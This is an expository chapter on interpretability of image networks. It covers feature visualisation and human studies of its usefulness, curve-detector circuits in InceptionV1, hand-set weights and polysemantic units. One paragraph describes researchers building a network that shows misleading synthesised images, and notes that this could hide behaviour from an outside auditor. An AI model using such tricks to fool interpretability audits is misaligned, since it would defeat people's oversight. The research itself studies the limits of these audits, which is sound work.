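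Accuracy on the house numbers rose from 81.4 to 85.0 per cent, slightly above a three-layer convolutional network. On a set of photographs with 100 classes, the procedure didn't improve accuracy, but the convolutional network also did worse than the original kernel machine there. So edge detectors arise when a learner keeps amplifying the changes in a patch that most affect its predictions, and they don't require a particular architecture or the usual way of training a network.

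Why ordinary training should do this is less settled. Beaglehole and colleagues proved the formula for a single step of gradient descent, starting from weights of zero and under some further assumptions, whereas real training takes many steps from random weights. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) points out that nothing in first principles requires the relation to hold throughout training. It derives an alternative for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. At the end of such training, the pull of the penalty on each weight exactly balances the pull of the prediction error. For a layer with inputs x, this balance implies

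λWᵀW = −average of (e xᵀ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and e is the gradient of the error with respect to x. This holds for any network that has fully converged. The paper also uses the balance to derive why the earlier formula usually holds, and suggests that the new one may be the more accurate of the two at convergence.

### Recurring shapes in deeper layers

Researchers can display the kernels of every layer in a depthwise-separable network as images, because each kernel is a two-dimensional grid of numbers. The network splits convolution into two steps. First, each kernel slides across the activations of a single unit from the previous layer, and then a separate set of weights mixes the results.

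Earlier researchers had sorted millions of such kernels with a clustering algorithm and found only a few types, which resemble a Gaussian (a smooth blob) and its derivatives. In one dimension, rough versions are (1, 2, 1), which blurs, (−1, 0, 1), which detects an edge, and (1, −2, 1), which detects a thin line. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) fitted formulas to eight recurring shapes from networks based on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. Networks with the idealised shapes in place of the learned kernels performed almost as well.

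This is good evidence that the exact weights in these kernels matter little, but it doesn't show what the deep units respond to. An edge detector in a late layer finds places where some earlier unit's activation rises from left to right. If that earlier unit responds to fur, the kernel marks the left edge of a furry region, but the kernel's shape doesn't reveal what the earlier unit responds to. Most of the information is in the mixing weights, which don't form a picture.

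### Finding images and making them

For deeper units, researchers therefore look at responses instead of weights. The simplest method is to run many photographs through the network, average the unit's activations over all positions in each photograph, and keep the photographs with the highest averages. If the top nine all show dogs' heads, the unit probably responds to something about dogs' heads.

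Dogs' eyes usually come with dogs' faces, so the unit might respond to the eyes, the whole face or the fur around it. This is the problem of correlated inputs again. The photographs show what tends to be present when the unit responds strongly, but some of it may have no influence on the unit.

The other method synthesises an image. It holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels, usually starting from random noise, to increase the activation. Written as an objective, the task is to find the image x that maximises

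a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's average activation, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The procedure is gradient ascent, which works like gradient descent except that it adds each step instead of subtracting it. Since the image starts as noise, anything recognisable in it should be there because it raised the activation. Supporters of the method consider this its main advantage over photographs.

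Without the penalty, the result usually looks like noise, even though the unit responds to it very strongly. The model x₁ − x₂ shows one likely reason. Its gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, so fifty steps of size 0.1 from zero lead to the input (5, −5). Each value alone is between two and three standard deviations from average, but the pair is practically impossible, because x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together in the data and (5, −5) would require an outcome y of 10, ten standard deviations from its average. Gradient ascent follows the weights, and in deep layers, as Kindermans and colleagues found, the weights mostly cancel irrelevant variation. An image has tens of thousands of pixels, so there are many ways to raise an activation by combining values that never occur together in photographs.

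Most of the work in making these images goes into the regularisers, the constraints that keep them looking natural. One common regulariser penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. If the penalty R is the sum of squared differences along a row, then R is 3 for the row 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1 for the row 1, 1, 0, 0, although both rows have the same total brightness. Another regulariser shifts or rotates the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns the unit still responds to after these movements can build up. To get several images for one unit, researchers can also add a term that rewards differences between them. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, became the standard guide to these techniques, and most of the later tests use its version of the method.

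The regularisers make the finished picture reflect the researchers' idea of what an image should look like as well as the unit's response. If a unit responds to fine speckle, a smoothness penalty will hide that.

### Dumbbells with arms attached

In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) gave the best-known example of what such images can reveal. They synthesised images for whole classes, constraining neighbouring pixels to be correlated as they are in photographs. The images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but always with a muscular arm attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

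Like the asthma rule in the pneumonia data, the arms reflect a real association in the training examples, which the model uses but which would mislead anyone who relied on it to define a dumbbell. The top photographs for this class would probably have shown arms too, but a viewer might have dismissed them as background, which is harder to do when the image started as noise.

The picture suggests that adding an arm raises the dumbbell score, at least in synthesised images like this one. It doesn't show that the network would miss a dumbbell lying on the floor or mistake a bare arm for a dumbbell. Testing that would require running photographs of both through the network, and the post doesn't report such a test.

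### Can people use the pictures?

For several years, the case for synthesised images was mostly that they looked informative. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much people learn from them about units in InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it as little as possible. They then looked at two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and chose the one they thought activated it more strongly, a choice they would get right 50 per cent of the time by guessing.

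The reference images were either synthesised images or photographs. People chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with photographs and 82 per cent with synthesised images, and they were also faster and more confident with photographs. The researchers had included the photographs as a baseline for the synthesised images to beat. The experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 others found the same ordering and a wider gap. Experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference. It also mattered little whether the researchers picked units at random or chose ones that look especially clear, which counters a common suspicion that published examples are unrepresentative.

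Photographs may have an unfair advantage because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain how units behave on natural images. That is a fair reply given this purpose, but the test doesn't measure the main advantage claimed for synthesised images, which is that they can separate features that occur together. If eyes and faces always occur together, a participant can pick the right photograph without knowing which of them the unit responds to.

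Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), designed a task that does depend on this difference. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covered. One patch was placed where covering the image reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more strongly. Someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes, for example, should choose the copy with the eyes visible. Each of the 323 online participants saw one kind of reference image or none.

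| Task | Synthesised images | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, 10 people | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| The same task, 23 other people | 72% | 91% | – |
| The same, with a single reference image | 65% | 73% | – |
| Choose between two covered copies | 68% | 67% | 60% |

In the last task, synthesised images were no better than photographs. Mixing the two kinds didn't help, and neither did blurring everything in the photographs except the most important patch. People with no reference images got 60 per cent right, perhaps because they guessed that the unit responded to the most prominent object. Reference images raised accuracy by about eight percentage points. Even two of the researchers who did the task reached only 73 per cent at best, with photographs.

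These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that synthesised images isolate what causes a unit to respond. The images may still contain causal information that people are poor at extracting, but that is a weak defence of the images, because their purpose is to inform people.

### Larger and newer networks

All of this concerns InceptionV1, a network from 2014. There were reasons to expect units in later networks to be easier to interpret. Larger networks have more units, so each might need to represent fewer things, and networks trained on more data make decisions that agree better with people's. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested 767 units from nine networks by giving the two-photograph task to more than 1,900 people. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt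 model with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million labelled images and others on 400 million images from the web.

None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent for all nine networks, and slightly lower for the two most modern designs than for the oldest. Synthesised images helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers tested both. They did not test synthesised images for vision transformers, a different architecture with no generally accepted method for producing them. One network had been trained to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Its synthesised images helped more than those from the same network with ordinary training, but still less than photographs.

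The result that should worry users most came from making the task harder. In the main task, the two test photographs came from the ends of a unit's activation range. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the task with less extreme photographs, first taking them from around the 99th percentile, where the unit still responds more strongly than it does to about 99 out of 100 photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with synthesised images.

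Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. This is evidence against the objection that the harder test is unfair because a unit's most extreme responses are a separate kind of behaviour. So most of a unit's activity in normal use is in a range where people learn very little from these pictures.

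### What a maximum can't tell

There is also a mathematical reason to expect this. An image that maximises a function reveals one point of that function. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined what can be inferred about the rest of the function from that point. They assumed a perfect version of the method, which finds the images with the highest and lowest possible activations and reports both values, and asked whether a user could then predict the activation for a new image.

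They proved that for neural networks in general there is no guarantee of doing better than always guessing the midpoint between the two values. The user may not even be able to tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Suppose a function of one input never decreases, and goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. It may stay near 0 until x = 0.9 and then rise sharply, or it may rise sharply at x = 0.1 and then stay near 1. Both functions have the same minimum and maximum, but at x = 0.5 the first is near 0 and the second is near 1.

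The result applies even to linear models with more than one input. If two pixels can each vary between 0 and 1, the models 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), but they give 0.9 and 0.1 for the image (1, 0). When each pixel has its own limits, the image that maximises the output shows only the sign of each weight. Printed first-layer kernels don't have this problem, because we know all their weights. A guarantee is possible if we have strong extra knowledge about the function, such as that it is linear with a single input, or that its value can't change quickly between similar images.

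These worst-case results show that some other function always fits the same pictures but behaves differently. A trained network need not be that other function. People in the experiments predicted activations better than chance, so the pictures carry some information about actual units. But the theorem implies that even a better optimiser or regulariser could not make the pictures sufficient by themselves.

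Geirhos and colleagues also deliberately built such a misleading function. They added a few units to InceptionV1, including a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images with over 99 per cent accuracy. In one example, the altered unit copies a feather unit when the input is a photograph and a doughnut unit when it is a synthesised image, so an image synthesised to activate it shows doughnuts. When they altered every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A company could in principle use this trick to hide something from an outside auditor.

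The trap relies on synthesised images and photographs activating different units on their way to the same response, which may also happen in ordinary networks that contain no trap. To check, the researchers synthesised an image for each class in an unaltered InceptionV1 and compared its activations in every layer with those of photographs of that class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthesised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

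Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthesised images do not explain how the network processes natural ones. This seems too strict for the earliest layers, since an image can show the right object in unnatural colours and textures. The low scores in the middle layers are stronger evidence for their conclusion, because units there are thought to respond to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should activate the units for cat parts.

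### Pictures as hypotheses

The best defence of synthesised images is that they can suggest what a unit responds to, and other tests can then check the suggestion. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images only to explore, never to confirm, and always together with photographs. The guide from 2017 had already warned that the technique would not give a satisfactory understanding by itself. In the dumbbell example, the picture raised a specific question that nobody had thought to ask, and a few photographs could answer it. Researchers studying curve-detecting units in InceptionV1 likewise used synthesised images as one of several lines of evidence.

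On this view, the human experiments matter less than they seem to. A picture that suggests the right hypothesis half the time is useful if the hypothesis is easy to test, even if people do badly with the picture alone. But the defence also rules out the common practice of printing a synthesised image next to a unit and labelling the unit "dog head detector" without testing the label.

Testing every unit with human participants is impractical. InceptionV1 alone has about seven thousand units, and testing them all would cost around $25,000 by the 2023 study's estimate. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program. Using an existing model of how similar two images look to people, it compares both test photographs with the reference photographs and estimates the probability that a participant would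 choose correctly. Across units, its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used it to predict the easiest and hardest units in two networks before testing people on them, and results from 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

With this program they scored more than 70 million units from 835 networks. InceptionV1 scored as the easiest to interpret, and more accurate networks tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.54). Within a single training run, the average score rose steeply during the first pass through the data, then declined while accuracy kept improving. The researchers suspect that networks first learn simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replace them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise.

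The program measures only whether the photographs that activate a unit strongly look alike and differ from those that don't. It uses neither the network's weights nor any information about what the unit computes, yet this is nearly enough to reproduce what people do. Even an untrained network scores above chance, because its random units depend heavily on colour. So a high score, from the program or from people, means that a unit's strongest photographs have something visible in common, not that anybody has identified what the unit contributes to the classification.

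Other automated methods state the hypothesis in words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes pipelines in which a language model writes an explanation of a unit and another stage verifies it, usually by predicting the unit's activations from the explanation and comparing them with the real ones. An explanation such as "responds to an arm holding a weight" can fail this check, and a researcher can test it on weak and moderate activations as well as the extreme ones in the pictures. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) considers automating such steps real progress, but judges that fully automating current methods would still not produce satisfactory explanations of how a model behaves.

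## Curve detectors in InceptionV1: reading an algorithm from the weights

The most thorough attempt to test a label for a unit concerns ten units in InceptionV1 that seem to respond to curved lines. A group at OpenAI worked on them in 2020 and 2021, first measuring what the units respond to and then tracing the weights that produce the response. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, introduced the project with three claims about neural networks in general:

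1. Features are the basic elements of a network. A feature is a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of units, and it is often just a single unit.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. The group calls this universality.

Olah and colleagues described the claims as speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

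Many researchers doubted even the first claim. Some thought that image networks respond mainly to texture, and that people had misread the units that looked meaningful. Curves are a useful test because they are more complex than edges, which nearly everyone agrees first-layer units detect, but simpler than ears or faces, which sceptics doubt that units detect. They are also easy to draw. The ten units are in layer 3b, the fifth from the image, so researchers can feasibly trace their connections back to the pixels.

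"This unit detects curves" can mean several things, and the group split it into four claims.

| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The curve itself raises the activation, rather than something that tends to accompany curves | Synthesised images, and tracing a photograph's effect through the previous layer |
| Generality | The unit responds to many curves, whatever their radius, colour or brightness | Drawn curves |
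| Purity | The unit has no second, unrelated job | Hand labels for images from the unit's whole activation range |
| Family | Together, the ten units cover every orientation | Rotated photographs and drawn curves |

### Sorting 800 images by hand

Most of the detailed work was on unit 379 of layer 3b (3b:379). Its weighted sum averages about −200 before the ReLU, so the unit usually outputs zero. It is active in about 11 per cent of cases, and strong activations are far rarer than weak ones.

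Many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379 show clocks, so someone who saw only those might take it for a clock detector. To check the rest of the range, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images without seeing their activations. He drew a fixed number at random from each band of activation, so that weak and negative responses were as likely to appear as strong ones. He used four labels: a curve in the unit's orientation, an imperfect curve (such as one that is too flat or interrupted by a corner), no curve, and a curve facing more than 45 degrees away from the unit's orientation.

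Images with strong activations nearly always contained a suitable curve, those near zero tended to contain straight lines, and the most negative ones contained curves facing the wrong way. This is much better evidence than a row of the photographs that activate the unit most. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people learn very little about a unit's moderate responses from such photographs.

The result looks less clear when we account for how often each level of activation occurs. Strong activations are so rare that, by this estimate, most of the images that count as curves produce a weak response or none. Labelling errors may explain part of this. If a labeller wrongly sees a curve in 1 per cent of 10,000 images that don't activate the unit, that adds 100 false curves, which could easily outnumber the real ones.

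The group preferred to weight each case by its activation, as a rough measure of its influence on later layers. Suppose a unit is active 100 times, 90 times at strength 1 and 10 times at strength 20. The strong cases are 10 per cent of the total but contribute 200 of the 290 points of activation, or 69 per cent. Measured this way, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the expected activation of 3b:379.

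The group attributes the remaining 45 per cent to labelling errors and to noisy images that wrongly activate the unit. Cammarata had trouble with faint curves because he began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of images. To find curves he had missed, the group multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the weights leading to 3b:379, and synthesised an image from the result. This revealed subtle curves in many images he had labelled as unrelated.

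I don't think this settles whether 3b:379 responds only to curves. The units with large weights into it are mostly simpler curve and line detectors, so an image synthesised from them will tend to contain curves, whatever is in the photograph. The check could still have revealed something unrelated, such as fur or lettering, and would probably have revealed a large second role. But having a second person label the same images would have been a more independent test. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that the unit responds mainly to curves.

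### Drawing the curves

Photographs aren't labelled with the radius and orientation of every curve in them, so the group also drew curves of known radius and orientation, a method borrowed from research on animal vision. The best drawings raised a curve unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Filling in the shapes or changing their colour made little difference.

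The group then tested sharp corners to check whether the units respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation. A corner produced some response when one of its sides lined up with part of the preferred curve, and more when both did. When the researchers rounded the corner in stages, the strongest response increased at every stage. Straight edges produced a partial response, but only in a narrow band of orientations.

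I think these drawings are also the best evidence for causality. A drawn curve has no clock face or wheel around it, so the things that usually accompany curves in photographs can't be responsible for a strong response to it. The group relied more on synthesised images, but in the experiments with covered patches, people learned no more about causes from those than from photographs.

The same drawings produced the main evidence that the detectors' behavior isn't simple. When the group plotted the response against orientation and curvature, the region of strong activation contained thin wisps. Barely visible changes to a drawing moved the activation by several standard deviations. The group found the same fragility in other families of units, as early as the edge detectors in the second layer, and expected it to be worse if it varied all the pixels freely. So the description "responds less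 and less as the curve turns away" is right as a broad trend, but it can be badly wrong about two nearly identical drawings.

The units also respond more strongly when the curve has short lines at right angles to it, like the teeth of a comb, and the label "curve detector" doesn't cover this. It might be because wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim, or because it helps the network detect fur, or it might be a side effect of how the earlier layers are wired. It isn't clear which explanation is right.

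For the family claim, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one of the units. As its activation fell, that of the unit for the next orientation rose. But the ten units do not cover the circle evenly. There are two large gaps on one side and smaller ones on the opposite side, which units that respond to two different orientations partly fill. (Researchers later found detectors for missing orientations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that looks for combinations of units, as *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports.)

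### How lines add up to a curve

Everything so far describes how a unit's output depends on the input image. The second half of the project explains how the network computes that output. In his slides for *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah says that researchers have to understand the units before the weights, because weights beyond the first layer multiply the outputs of other units, not pixels.

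A simplified example shows what becomes possible once the earlier units have names. Suppose a unit looks at three neighbouring places (left, middle and right) and its inputs are three kinds of line detector. To make it respond to an arch, we could choose these weights:

| Earlier unit | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Level line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling line | −1 | 0 | 1 |

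An arch rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A cup, the same shape upside down, falls, levels out and rises, so its sum is −1 + 1 − 1 = −1. If the unit adds a constant of −1 before the ReLU, the results are:

| Shape | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Arch | 3 | 2 |
| Sharp corner pointing up | 2 | 1 |
| Level line | 1 | 0 |
| Cup | −1 | 0 |

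The arch detector responds partially to the corner because the corner has the rising and falling sides but no level top. Swapping the first and last rows of its weights turns it into a cup detector.

The circuit that Olah and colleagues found works on the same principle, with more orientations and positions. Layer 3a, just before 3b, contains simpler curve detectors. The weights from one of these to a 3b unit form a 5-by-5 grid. When the two units detect the same orientation, the positive weights trace the curve that the 3b unit detects. At each point along that curve, a smaller curve running along the tangent excites the 3b unit. When the 3a unit detects the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative, so an opposing curve inhibits the 3b unit. If the two orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the curve where the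 orientations match better.

Some of the negative weights may cancel unwanted responses in other inputs, as subtraction can in the two-variable model x₁ − x₂. The curve detectors in 3a respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but those in 3b do not respond to them. Suppose a 3a arch unit has an activation of 1 for an arch and 0.3 for a cup, and a cup unit has the reverse. Subtracting 0.3 times the cup unit from the arch unit gives 0.91 for an arch and exactly 0 for a cup. If InceptionV1 works this way, that would also be a reason to compare weights with measured responses, as the group does, because a negative weight alone isn't enough to determine its function.

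The group traced the curve detectors' connections back to the image. Edge detectors with striped kernels feed units that respond to rough lines. Those units feed others that respond to cleaner lines and small curves, which feed the curve detectors in 3b. Later layers use the curve detectors to build units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, as one would expect if the detectors carry information about curves.

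The arrangement of a curve unit's weights rotates with its preferred orientation. Because of this symmetry, an explanation of one unit largely covers the other nine. The explanation is still incomplete, because Olah and colleagues do not understand the role of many small weights. The 5-by-5 grids are also slightly idealised. InceptionV1 computes this connection in two steps with a ReLU in between, but the grids come from multiplying the two sets of weights together as if the ReLU weren't there.

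### Setting the weights by hand

If the explanation is right, someone should be able to use it to build curve detectors without copying the trained weights. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021). They wrote a small Python program that fills in about 50,000 weights of a blank network, for hundreds of units in five layers, without any training. The program follows the same sequence as InceptionV1.

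They then showed the same drawn curves to both networks. They report that the artificial units approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, considers the resemblance close and takes it as a sign that the group had correctly decomposed this part of InceptionV1. Rabiza compares this approach to biology, where scientists explain a mechanism by identifying its parts, working out what each part does, and sometimes rebuilding the whole as a model.

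The rebuilt network left out the parts of the circuit that make the original units robust to colour and texture. This robustness matters more in photographs, where a curve may be the edge of a furry ear against a lawn, than in line drawings, which contain little besides the line. The group calls detecting curves across natural images a difficult and arguably unsolved problem in traditional computer vision. The hand-set network therefore reproduces the circuit's geometry, but robustness to colour and texture may be the harder part.

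An approximate match also doesn't show that the two networks work the same way inside. Breiman's regressions predicted about equally well from different inputs, and quite different weights could presumably produce similar responses to drawn curves. The test is stronger than a comparison of outputs because the researchers first read the rules off the trained weights and wrote them down. If they had misread an important connection, their network would probably have failed.

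Olah's slides describe a more direct test on another circuit, which recognises animals' heads. InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways, which inhibit each other before later units combine them. When the group removed a unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. The explanation predicted this particular failure, so the test could have shown it to be wrong.

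Language models can now set weights too. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write out a network that plays the video game Breakout, in one reply and without running any code. In three runs, its networks scored 514, 550 and 307. An earlier network by the same model scored 517 with only 815 of its 20,486 weights nonzero. Two language models separately translated one of Astra's Breakout networks into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions the researchers tested.

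Handwritten digits were much harder. Astra wrote networks with detectors for strokes, bars and the insides of loops, as a person might, and they classified 50 per cent of the test images correctly on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit is 82 per cent accurate, and a trained network of the same size is 97 per cent accurate. Goworek and colleagues conclude that writing weights works best when there is a program to translate. Drawn curves nearly meet that condition because a few geometrical rules describe them. Photographs are probably more like the digits, which would fit with what the hand-set curve network left out.

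### A network whose weights follow from the task

Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (2023) worked out what the weights of a much smaller network had to be. In *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity*, they trained convolutional networks to estimate the radius of a disk in an image. They also studied a one-dimensional version, where the input is a row of brightness values with a bright stretch, or pulse, in the middle, and the "radius" is half the width of the pulse. They give a full derivation for the pulse but only a partial explanation for the disk.

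The network for the pulse has a single kernel. It adds a constant to the kernel's outputs, applies the ReLU, and takes a weighted sum of the results. The kernel looked like an edge detector, but the researchers couldn't see at first what the constant and the final weights were for. They then asked how an engineer would solve the problem with only these parts.

An edge-detecting kernel gives zero on the flat stretches, a positive peak at the left edge of the pulse and a negative peak at the right edge. The height of the peaks depends on the contrast between the pulse and its background, but the answer must not. This is what the constant is for. With a constant of 0.2 and a kernel scaled so that each peak is as high as the contrast, we get:

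| Contrast | Kernel's output (left edge, flat, right edge) | After adding 0.2 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8, 0, −0.8 | 1.0, 0.2, −0.6 | 1.0, 0.2, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.7, 0.2, −0.3 | 0.7, 0.2, 0 |

The left edge still depends on the contrast. The right edge is now a gap in a background of 0.2, with the same depth in both rows. (This fails for contrasts below 0.2, so the constant has to be small.) The final weights must therefore use only the right half of the row to measure where the gap is.

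Let the row run from 0 to 1 with the pulse centred at 1/2, so that the right edge is at 1/2 + r. Call the constant c and the width of the gap g, and choose final weights a that average zero over the right half. The flat background then contributes nothing, and the gap removes c × g × a(1/2 + r) from the sum. If the network adds 1/4 at the end, its output is

1/4 − c × g × a(1/2 + r)

and this equals r if

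a(1/2 + r) = (1/4 − r) / (c × g)

So the final weights should be zero on the left and fall in a straight line on the right. With c = 0.2 and g = 0.02, a pulse of radius 0.1 has its gap where the weight is 37.5. The gap removes 0.004 × 37.5 = 0.15, and the output is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.1, which matches the radius.

The trained weights closely resembled the derived ones. Dagès and colleagues attribute most of the differences to simplifications in the analysis, which assumes, for example, that the signal has almost no noise or blur.

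The analysis also explains why the network fails when the pulse is darker than its background. The peaks change places, so the gap of constant depth is on the left, where the final weights are zero, and the right edge has a peak that depends on the contrast. Dagès and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this network can't handle bright and dark pulses together, whatever its weights. A network they trained on both kinds got the radius wrong. Adding a second convolutional layer solves the problem.

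This result is stronger than the one for curve detectors. Cammarata and colleagues showed that a certain set of rules is enough to produce units that respond to curves. Dagès and colleagues also showed that hardly any other solution would work within their architecture. They could show this because the pulse has an exact radius and they knew how all the data were generated. Nobody has a formula for what counts as a curve in a photograph, so the weights of 3b:379 can't be derived from one.

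### Curves in a vision transformer

The value of explaining these ten units depends partly on whether other networks have the same circuit. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, a VGG network and a ResNet, and had seen some low-level features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal. Two units in different networks can have highly correlated activations without detecting the same thing. For example, a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would often be active together. Finding the same features connected by the same arrangement of weights would be better evidence. Olah also mentions exceptions, such as some networks trained to play Atari games, which seem to learn few meaningful features.

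The group had found curve detectors only in convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looks for them in vision transformers. These models cut an image into patches and process each one using information from all the others, instead of sliding kernels across the image. Their individual units are hard to interpret, so the study uses sparse autoencoders to split each layer's activations into components. People labelled about 6,600 of these components across three models.

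The second layer of one of these models contains components that respond to curves. Each responds most strongly to a particular angle, and together they cover the full range. The study then traces the inputs to a component one layer further on, which responds to the upper half of a curve. It estimates the influence of each earlier component by multiplying a gradient by the difference between the component's activation and its median, and keeps the most influential ones. In the resulting circuit, colour contrasts combine into lines, then into a curve, and finally into a more complex curve, which is close to the sequence in InceptionV1.

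This is the best support so far for universality, but it covers less than the original circuit did. To keep the circuits small, the study averages each component over all image patches. It therefore shows that line detectors feed curve detectors, but not whether they do so along the tangent, which was the most distinctive part of the InceptionV1 finding. The method also bypasses the steps in which patches exchange information, so we still don't know how the transformer assembles a curve from neighbouring patches. The estimated connections are only moderately reliable. In a test on 1,500 images, using circuits for whole classes, removing the selected components in one layer reduced the activations of those selected in later layers by about 55 per cent on average, compared with 36 per cent for randomly chosen ones.

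It's also unclear what we can conclude from the shared circuit. These networks all learn from photographs, which are full of edges and curved outlines, and combining short lines may be the easiest way to detect a curve. If so, the similarity is less surprising and gives little reason to expect equally similar circuits for dogs or cars.

### Ten units out of ten thousand

The group expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. In 2020, Olah put the number of units in InceptionV1 at about 10,000 (Zimmermann and colleagues estimate 7,000, presumably because they count units differently). At three months for every ten units, studying all 10,000 would take 250 years.

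That is certainly too pessimistic, because units come in families, the methods now exist, and few units need as much attention. Olah reported that the team already understood about 3,000 units quite well, including around 80 per cent of those in the early layers. But the first five layers have only 1,056 units, so the team understood a much smaller share of the later layers. And "quite well" can't mean that each of the 3,000 went through the same tests as 3b:379. Curves were also a favourable choice, because the drawing experiment on a dog-head unit requires a three-dimensional model of a dog, and the circuit behind such a unit passes through more layers.

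The group answers that the basics of a family of units are usually easy to see, and that its first impression of the curve detectors was correct. But first impressions come from synthesised images and the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, and one of the group's own examples shows that they can mislead. Unit 406 in layer 4a, the next layer after 3b, looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds, confusingly, at two other angles. Photographs from the dataset suggest that it is better described as a detector for the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

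## Units that respond to unrelated things, and the search for better components

Unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Cats and cars have no obvious link, unlike the three angles of unit 4a:406. According to Olah and colleagues, the images synthesised for 4e:55 contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not some subtle property that all of these share. They call a unit "polysemantic" if it responds to several unrelated things.

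The method that worked for curves, naming every unit and then interpreting the weights between them, doesn't work with polysemantic units. Suppose 4e:55 has a positive weight into a later unit that detects lorries. The weight makes sense for car fronts, but cats' faces also raise the lorry unit's activation unless another weight cancels the effect, so we can't understand the weight without looking at many others. A weight between two units with five meanings each also stands for 25 connections, which nobody can examine separately.

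### Two circuits behind one unit

Cats' faces and car fronts may share a property that people don't see, in which case 4e:55 detects only one thing. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez tested this idea in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022), using a similar unit in AlexNet that responds most strongly to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If a single hidden property produced both responses, the network would compute them in the same way, and it would be impossible to remove one response and keep the other.

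They first scored every connection that leads to the unit. A connection is the sheet of weights between one unit and a unit in the next layer. Its score is the activations it produces multiplied by the gradient of the unit's response, which estimates how much the response would change without that connection. They calculated the scores using only terrier pictures and set the lowest-scoring connections to zero, without retraining. Then they started again from the full network and did the same with the cylinder pictures.

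As Hamblin and colleagues removed more connections, the terrier circuit lost its response to cylinders sooner than its response to terriers, and the cylinder circuit did the opposite. The two circuits used much the same first-layer units but diverged in later layers. As a control, they divided the pictures at random into two halves, each with both terriers and cylinders. The circuits for these halves were nearly identical, and each preserved the unit's responses to the other half. A second unit, which responds to monkeys' faces and to written text, gave the same result.

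This is good evidence against a hidden shared property, at least for these two units. Other units may be harder to separate, because the researchers had picked units whose strongest images fall into separate clusters, and the network's training included a penalty that pushes whole connections towards zero. Separate circuits also don't prove that a unit's meanings are unrelated. In a unit that detects concentric circles, Hamblin and colleagues found that the circuits for arcs at two different angles shared less than a tenth of their connections, even though people think of those arcs as parts of one shape.

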